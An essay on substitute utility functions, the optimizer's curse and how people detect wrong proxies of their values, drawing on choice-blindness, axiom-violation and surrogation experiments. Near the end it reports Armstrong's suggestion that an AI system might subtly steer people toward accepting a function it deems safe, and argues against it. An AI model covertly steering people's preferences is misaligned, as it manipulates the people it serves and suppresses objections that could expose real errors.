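The effect can be large. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options, the average is 1.54. The effect is smaller if the options really differ, because the best one is then easier to identify. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that this reduction is smaller than the original paper stated. If the true values of three options are one standard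 deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. Errors that all the estimates share also reduce the effect, because they don't favour one option over another.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. When they aren't, the highest estimate can also be the wrong choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. Suppose a flat-hunter's scores for homes average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An ordinary flat has an estimate of 60 with an error of 5, and a houseboat has an estimate of 70 with an error of 20. If everything is normally distributed, the adjusted scores are

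$$50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} \times 10 = 58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 20^2} \times 20 = 54.$$

The flat is now ahead, because the houseboat's high score was probably partly due to error. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a calculation would come from. This is a serious problem for unfamiliar options, where the correction matters most.

The adjustment deals with random errors, but leaving out the man's friends causes a systematic one. Even if he measured the value of music perfectly, maximizing $\sqrt{x}$ would still lead him to choose 100 hours of it.

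### Ways to limit the damage

Armstrong's proposal to give less weight to answers about extreme cases is a rough version of Smith and Winkler's adjustment. He also suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a slightly lower score, which other considerations could outweigh. But some people have firm and considered views about extreme cases, and giving their answers less weight treats those views as uncertain.

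It is also hard to know how large a penalty to use, because the answers about music don't show which size is right. Suppose we subtract 1/16 of a point from $\sqrt{x}$ for each hour of music above 36. The penalised substitute is then highest at 64 hours, the best result the man can reach without seeing less of his friends. If we subtract only 1/32 of a point, it is highest at 100 hours, the same as with no penalty.

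Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider keeping the omitted attributes at their current levels. If the man always spends 36 hours with his friends, maximising $\sqrt{x}$ leads to 64 hours of music and a true utility of 14. They concede that keeping the omitted attributes fixed is difficult when there are many of them and nobody has a list.

Another of their remedies is to update the substitute regularly so that it covers what matters most at the time. When the man spends 64 hours on music and 36 with friends, an extra hour adds about 0.06 to his utility if spent on music and 0.08 if spent with friends. Switching the substitute to $\sqrt{y}$ would therefore improve his life until he spends 50 hours on each, where his true utility peaks at about 14.1. After that, $\sqrt{y}$ would do harm as well. So updating works only if someone reviews the changes often enough to keep up with them. Zhuang and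 Hadfield-Menell also have to assume that the machine lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps to raise the substitute. Without that assumption, the safest choice in their model is to switch the machine off immediately.

Keeping several candidate functions requires less supervision. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The pictures don't show whether the smile or the word matters. When the system meets a smiling face with the word "sad" on it, it should produce a candidate function for each possibility. In a comment on Steiner's post, a reader suggests looking for cases where such candidates disagree and asking the person about them. Steiner replies that people's answers also become less reliable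 in situations far from their experience.

If the modeller can't ask, one option is to keep all the candidate utility functions and recommend only changes that are acceptable under every one. Suppose the candidates for the man are $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Moving from 36 to 64 hours of music is acceptable under both. Moving from 64 to 100 hours raises the first from 8 to 10 but lowers the second from 14 to 10, so the modeller would not recommend it.

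Armstrong suggests combining the candidates with diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose the candidates are just $x$ and $y$. Their plain sum is 100 however the man divides his 100 hours, so maximizing it gives him no reason to keep any time for friends. The sum of their logarithms is highest at 50 hours each, and falls without limit as either number approaches zero.

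Mixing fails when candidates are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance. One candidate always favours a high balance, while another favours a high balance until a certain date and a low one afterwards. After that date they agree on nothing. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour or preferences pointed to it. He described conservative mixing as a placeholder, not a full method. Mixing also doesn't protect anything that every candidate omits. If none of them includes the man's friends, they will all favour 100 hours of music, and he will have to notice the omission himself.

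## How people notice that a substitute utility function is wrong

Suppose a man plans his free time using a utility function that leaves out his friends. He can notice the omission only by comparing the function with something else. If he had a complete statement of what he wants, he could use that instead. Without one, it is not obvious what he would compare the function with.

People can notice that a substitute utility function is wrong with only a partial standard of what is good. They can tell that a translation reads badly without being able to write a good one. Similarly, someone can tell that a month without friends is bad without knowing how many hours of music an evening with friends is worth. A partial standard is enough to reject a function, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

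A person might notice in several ways that a substitute utility function is wrong. He might dislike the plan it recommends, such as 100 hours of music, as soon as he sees it. He might notice that the function conflicts with a principle he accepts, such as never neglecting people who rely on him. Or he might follow the plan and be disappointed. All of these signs can mislead him, and they don't always agree.

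A person's past choices aren't enough to determine whether a substitute utility function is wrong. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, imagine buying a present for a friend who picks $x$ when the options are $x$ and $y$, but picks $y$ when $z$ is also available. One could argue for $y$, which the friend chose from the larger set, or for $x$, which the friend chose over $y$ in a direct comparison. From choices alone, we can't tell whether the friend made a mistake or has no consistent preference.

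Chambers and Hayashi work out which rules can turn such choices into a ranking. Their main condition is that if two sets of data each support $x$ over $y$, the combined data must too. Under some further conditions, the rule must score each option by how often the person picks it in each situation, multiplied by a weight for that situation. If a choice from the pair has a weight of 1 and a choice from the three has a weight of $w$, then $x$ scores 1 and $y$ scores $w$, so whoever sets $w$ decides which present to buy. Chambers and Hayashi therefore call the result a "suitable" proxy for the friend's welfare and don't claim it is a true preference. If the friend looks disappointed after unwrapping $x$, that is additional evidence, beyond the choices themselves.

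### Verdicts on particular cases

Armstrong's 2018 essay "Why we need a theory of human values" discusses judgments about particular cases. We can estimate what people want from what they choose, what they say, what they regret or enjoy, or what they would conclude after some idealised process of reflection. These methods measure different things, but in everyday life their results mostly agree. Armstrong compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, temperature and cloud cover change together there, so any of them can be used to measure "good weather". In the town's first warm rainstorm, the instruments give conflicting readings, and nobody can say which of them was measuring good weather.

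The methods also fail in ordinary situations, and people often see this at once. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games, so an observer who assumed they were playing to win would have misread their goal. People who watch horror films seek out fear, so a method that treated fear as a sign of a bad outcome would keep them away from films they enjoy. Few people could write down a general rule for when to trust behaviour or emotions, but most would agree that the methods are wrong in these two cases.

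Armstrong thinks relying on such judgments to patch a faulty method would be a mistake, because people disagree and the way a case is presented can sway them. He would prefer a theory of what human values are. His criticism of endless patching seems right, but the theory would need testing too, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it without asking whether what it implies about particular cases is acceptable.

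Armstrong's own procedure for combining partial preferences depends on people's ability to notice that a substitute utility function is wrong. He gives the example of a function that would end meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Almost anyone would reject that outcome, even if they couldn't say how much pain a friendship is worth. Armstrong also expects people to be much more troubled by losing something they value than by missing an equally large gain, although the two are equally bad for someone who maximises a utility function. Wei Dai replied that this wasn't true of him.

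If Armstrong is right about most people, they will tend to notice that a function is wrong when it takes away something they already have, but not when it keeps them from something they have never had. The man would notice if he lost his 36 hours a month with friends. If he had just moved to a new town, the same function could keep him from ever making friends there, and he might not notice because he wouldn't be losing anything familiar.

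### Accepting an answer that someone else changed

A modeller can check a function by reading its rankings back to the person only if people recognise their own preferences, and experiments on "choice blindness" give reason to doubt that they do.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included cases where people later said they had suspected something. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

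Faces may be a special case, because little depends on the choice and two faces can be about equally attractive. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg therefore ran a survey on moral questions in 2012. They asked 160 people how much they agreed with statements about moral principles or current controversies, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on the form. When people reviewed their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

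The other 31% noticed both reversals, and Hall and his colleagues report that most reversals went undetected, so people detected between 31% and 50% of them. That is better than for the faces but still poor for opinions about right and wrong.

People had little reason to suspect that a form would change while they were holding it, so these rates probably underestimate how well they would do if asked to look for errors. But a modeller who says "this is what you told us" creates the same misplaced trust, so a person's agreement with a function presented that way is weak evidence that the function is right.

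Reading answers back can also change what people prefer. When Johansson and colleagues, in later experiments, had people choose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the face they wrongly believed they had chosen before. So a person who accepts a false ranking may come to hold it, and the function would then match their preferences only because the check changed them.

### Doubts about an easier question

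A substitute function often replaces a hard question with an easier one. If the man were asked how good a month was, he could count his hours of music instead of judging the month as a whole. Psychologists have used this puzzle to study whether people notice such a replacement. A bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

A bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people answer 10 cents. The bat would then cost \$1.10 and the total would be \$1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. A common explanation is that people solve an easier puzzle in which the bat simply costs \$1.

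In 2013, Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé gave people the bat-and-ball puzzle and a version with different goods where the easy calculation was correct. People who got the puzzle wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version, so they seemed to have some sense that they hadn't answered the question they were asked. Eric Johnson, Elisabet Tubau and De Neys found the same drop in confidence in 2016 when people had to keep something else in memory while solving the puzzle, which suggests that the doubt doesn't need much deliberate thought.

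Other results are less encouraging. In another 2016 study, Eoin Travers, Jonathan Rolison and Aidan Feeney tracked how people moved a computer mouse towards their answers. People who chose the tempting wrong answer showed no sign of being drawn to the right one first. In 2023, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick reported 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, in which many people kept their first answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

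These findings are compatible if people feel a vague doubt but don't know what caused it. With a doubt like that, the man could look again at a plan for 100 hours of music and still not know that friends were missing. Puzzles are also easier to study than preferences, because everyone can check that the ball costs 5 cents, but there is no such check for the value of a month.

### Seeing one's own choices break a principle

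Principles could provide a firmer standard, because a person can accept one before knowing which choices violate it. Savage used a principle this way when he revised his answers to Allais's problems, writing of his reversed preference, "I have corrected an error". *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines the structure of his argument in light of economists' claims to identify people's hidden preferences. Savage corrected himself by a principle he already accepted, so his example doesn't justify an economist in correcting someone who has never accepted it.

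In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Violating independence was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse later confirmed the result with real payments.

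Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the axioms by asking people which principles they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. The 110 participants, mainly students, saw each principle as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice or to make that choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C.

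About 85% of people chose to have each axiom determine their choices. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A. Only about 10% chose those. But people who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

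Finally, people who had accepted an axiom and then violated it saw the rule and their own choices side by side. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. The table shows what they did. (The remaining cases were mixtures, such as changing choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

| Axiom | Violations | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
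|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three is also chosen from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
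| Dominance: choose the lottery with better chances of every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people recognised once they saw them. The overall figure depends on the mix of questions, since dominance alone accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, so the differences between the axioms are more informative. People usually corrected themselves when a violation was easy to see, such as choosing differently between the same two lotteries. They did so much less often for independence and dominance, which involve comparing probabilities. They may have had reasons for those violations, or they may not have understood them.

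Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version where making one's own choice cost \$1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, which weakens the case for independence. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the axiom 24% of the time. For the opposite of independence, which few people would defend, the figures were 31% and 22%. People who changed their choices to match independence may therefore have just been willing to follow whatever rule was on the screen. People with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, while those with lower scores more often changed their choices.

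Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They found no such evidence for consistency, although 79% of consistency violations led people to change their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck had recorded only seven violations of the opposite rule, which is very few for a comparison. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

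### When people break a principle on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method favours the axioms, because placing an axiom next to its absurd opposite makes it look more attractive and only people who have accepted an axiom get to revise. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposites and let everyone reconsider all their choices. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to violate an axiom, such as this pair.

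| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance. For any utility function over money, lottery 1 is therefore better by

$$0.04\,\bigl(u(9) - u(0)\bigr),$$

which is positive for anyone who would rather have €9 than nothing. But in the last column, someone who took lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that lottery 2 would have paid €30. An earlier experiment by Graham Loomes and colleagues used the same lotteries with smaller prizes, and 42% of its 90 participants chose lottery 2.

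Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and changing the choices to fit it. They count it as intentional if the person keeps violating the axiom and doesn't endorse it in the end. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify about half of their participants, of whom 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one. Dominance was the only axiom for which they didn't find significantly more intentional violations than mistakes.

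These results contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's less sharply than it seems from the headline figures. The experiments used different lotteries, and neither set is representative of everyday choices. In both experiments, people kept some violations when given the chance to revise them. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that effort and tiredness explain some of these, while Herweg and colleagues point to avoiding regret as a possible motive. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball ran a related experiment in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers broke each axiom into steps simple enough to seem self-evident and let the students reconsider any choices that conflicted. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms, but not with one related to avoiding regret.

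When a person's choices violate transitivity, someone fitting a utility function has reason to show them the choices again, because they will probably want to change one. A violation of independence or dominance is harder to interpret. If the person understands the conflict and still keeps their choices, the function probably leaves out something they care about, such as avoiding regret.

### Disappointment after the outcome

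People also learn that a function is wrong by following its recommendations. The man might enjoy his first week of music and feel lonely by the third. Experience can reveal an omission that no one thought to ask about, so it is a useful check on a function built from interviews.

But disappointment doesn't prove that the function is wrong. Someone who holds a garden party when the chance of sun is 90% will get rained on about one time in ten, even if the decision was right. Because of the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest estimated value also tends to turn out worse than its estimate, so even a person who always follows a reasonable function should expect to be disappointed more often than pleasantly surprised.

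It is also unclear which experience should count. Economists and psychologists distinguish decision utility, which accounts for what people choose, from experienced utility, which measures how good or bad an experience feels. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 men to put a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

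Suppose, for example, that the pain is 8 on a ten-point scale for the first minute of both trials, then falls steadily to 6 over the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Adding up the pain for each second gives $60 \times 8 = 480$ for the short trial and $480 + 30 \times 7 = 690$ for the long one. But Kahneman found that people's memories of an episode depend mainly on its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all on its length. The average pain at those two moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less bad.

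A utility function fitted to the men's choices would recommend the trial with more pain, while one fitted to their pain from moment to moment would recommend the trial that most of them declined. Someone who prefers an experience that leaves a better memory isn't obviously mistaken, since people live with their memories for much longer than 90 seconds. The second function has in its favor that nobody wants an extra 30 seconds of pain for its own sake, but most people wouldn't want to judge a marriage or a career only by adding up how each second felt.

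The same difficulty arises when people predict their own happiness. In 2012 Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people which option they would choose in hypothetical decisions and which would make them happier. One decision was between a job that paid \$80,000 and left plenty of time for sleep and a job that paid \$140,000 but left less. The two answers matched about 83% of the time, but the mismatches were systematic. For example, people chose the better-paid option more often than they expected it to make them happier.

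Some of these people may have been making a mistake about money. But Benjamin and colleagues found that their choices also depended on things besides their own happiness, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. A parent could take a better-paid job to support their children, knowing that the job will make them less happy, and still consider it the right choice. A utility function that measured only the parent's happiness would omit their concern for their children.

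Neither choices nor happiness is plainly the true utility, because choices can reflect faulty memory or prediction, and happiness leaves out part of what people want. When the two measures conflict, the modeller has reason to discuss the case with the person, but the conflict doesn't show which measure is wrong.

### When the measure becomes the goal

People who use a measure for long enough may stop comparing it with the goal it stands for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers might start to treat a survey score as if it were customer satisfaction, and then try to raise the score in ways that don't help customers.

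Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the goal it stands for, in experiments where people played the role of managers. In 2012 they reported more surrogation among people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than among people whose pay depended on several. People with several measures presumably notice that none of them is the goal, since the measures sometimes conflict. In 2013 they found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

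Surrogation is more serious than an ordinary failure to notice an error, because it affects the standard people would use to notice the error. Suppose the man uses an app that scores each month by its hours of music. At first he compares the score with how the month went. If he later judges the month by its score, a month with 100 hours of music and no friends will seem like his best so far. Someone who has never seen the app might spot the problem sooner than he does.

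Participants in an experiment play a manager for about an hour and have no real customers, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be when people measure something they care about personally. Loneliness is unpleasant whatever an app displays, so the man would have a reminder of his goal that a manager reading survey scores may never get. Surrogation seems most likely when the goal is distant or abstract and the measure is the only regular information about it.

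### Rejecting a function that is right

People can also reject an accurate function. Armstrong expects this to happen when a machine tells people what their true preferences are. They would probably object to being told and insist that their real preferences are subtly different. This resembles what psychologists call reactance, the tendency to resist whatever seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

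Some evidence for this comes from forecasting. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In a later study, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. A wish for control seems to explain this better than a wish for accuracy, since a tiny adjustment can hardly improve a forecast.

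A refusal to use a rule can be ambiguous in the same way. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, someone who agreed with transitivity might still have chosen for themselves because they expected to follow it anyway or disliked handing over the decision. People accepted the rules slightly more often when choosing for themselves cost \$1, so at least a few of the original refusals were not objections to the rules.

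Armstrong has suggested that if a function is safe, an AI system might be justified in subtly steering people towards accepting it. One reader asked why the system shouldn't let people change the function instead, since they might learn from the results. The reader also warned that people would trust the system less if they discovered the steering. Letting people change the function seems better, because nobody can be sure in advance that it is safe, and steering would also suppress objections from people who had found a real error.

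Together, the experiments suggest that people's reactions depend partly on who they think produced an answer. People often accept a false answer if they believe it is their own, and may resist a correct one if they believe someone else imposed it. None of these experiments presented the same utility function in both ways, so the size of this effect is unknown. A modeller could reduce both problems by presenting a ranking as a guess and making it easy to change.

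A person's objections and silence are imperfect evidence of whether a substitute utility function is wrong. Suppose the function makes 100 comparisons, of which 10 are wrong, and the person objects to 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Then 9 of the person's 12 objections are to right comparisons, and 7 of the 10 wrong comparisons draw no objection.

| | Person objects | Person doesn't object |
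|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong comparisons | 3 | 7 |
| 90 right comparisons | 9 | 81 |

Only 3 of the 12 objections are correct, so a modeller who accepted all of them would introduce more errors than they removed. But ignoring them would also be a mistake, because a comparison that draws an objection has a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with about 8% for one that doesn't. It makes sense to discuss the 12 objections further and to remain doubtful about the other 88 comparisons.

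The modeller won't know these rates in advance, but can plant some errors to estimate how many a person misses. Suppose the modeller adds 20 false comparisons, warns the person that some comparisons are deliberately false, and the person catches 6 of the 20, or 30%. If the person also finds 3 real errors that hold up after discussion, there are probably about $3/0.3 = 10$ real errors in total, 7 of them undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is least likely for omissions, because a modeller who hasn't thought of the man's friends can't plant an error about them.
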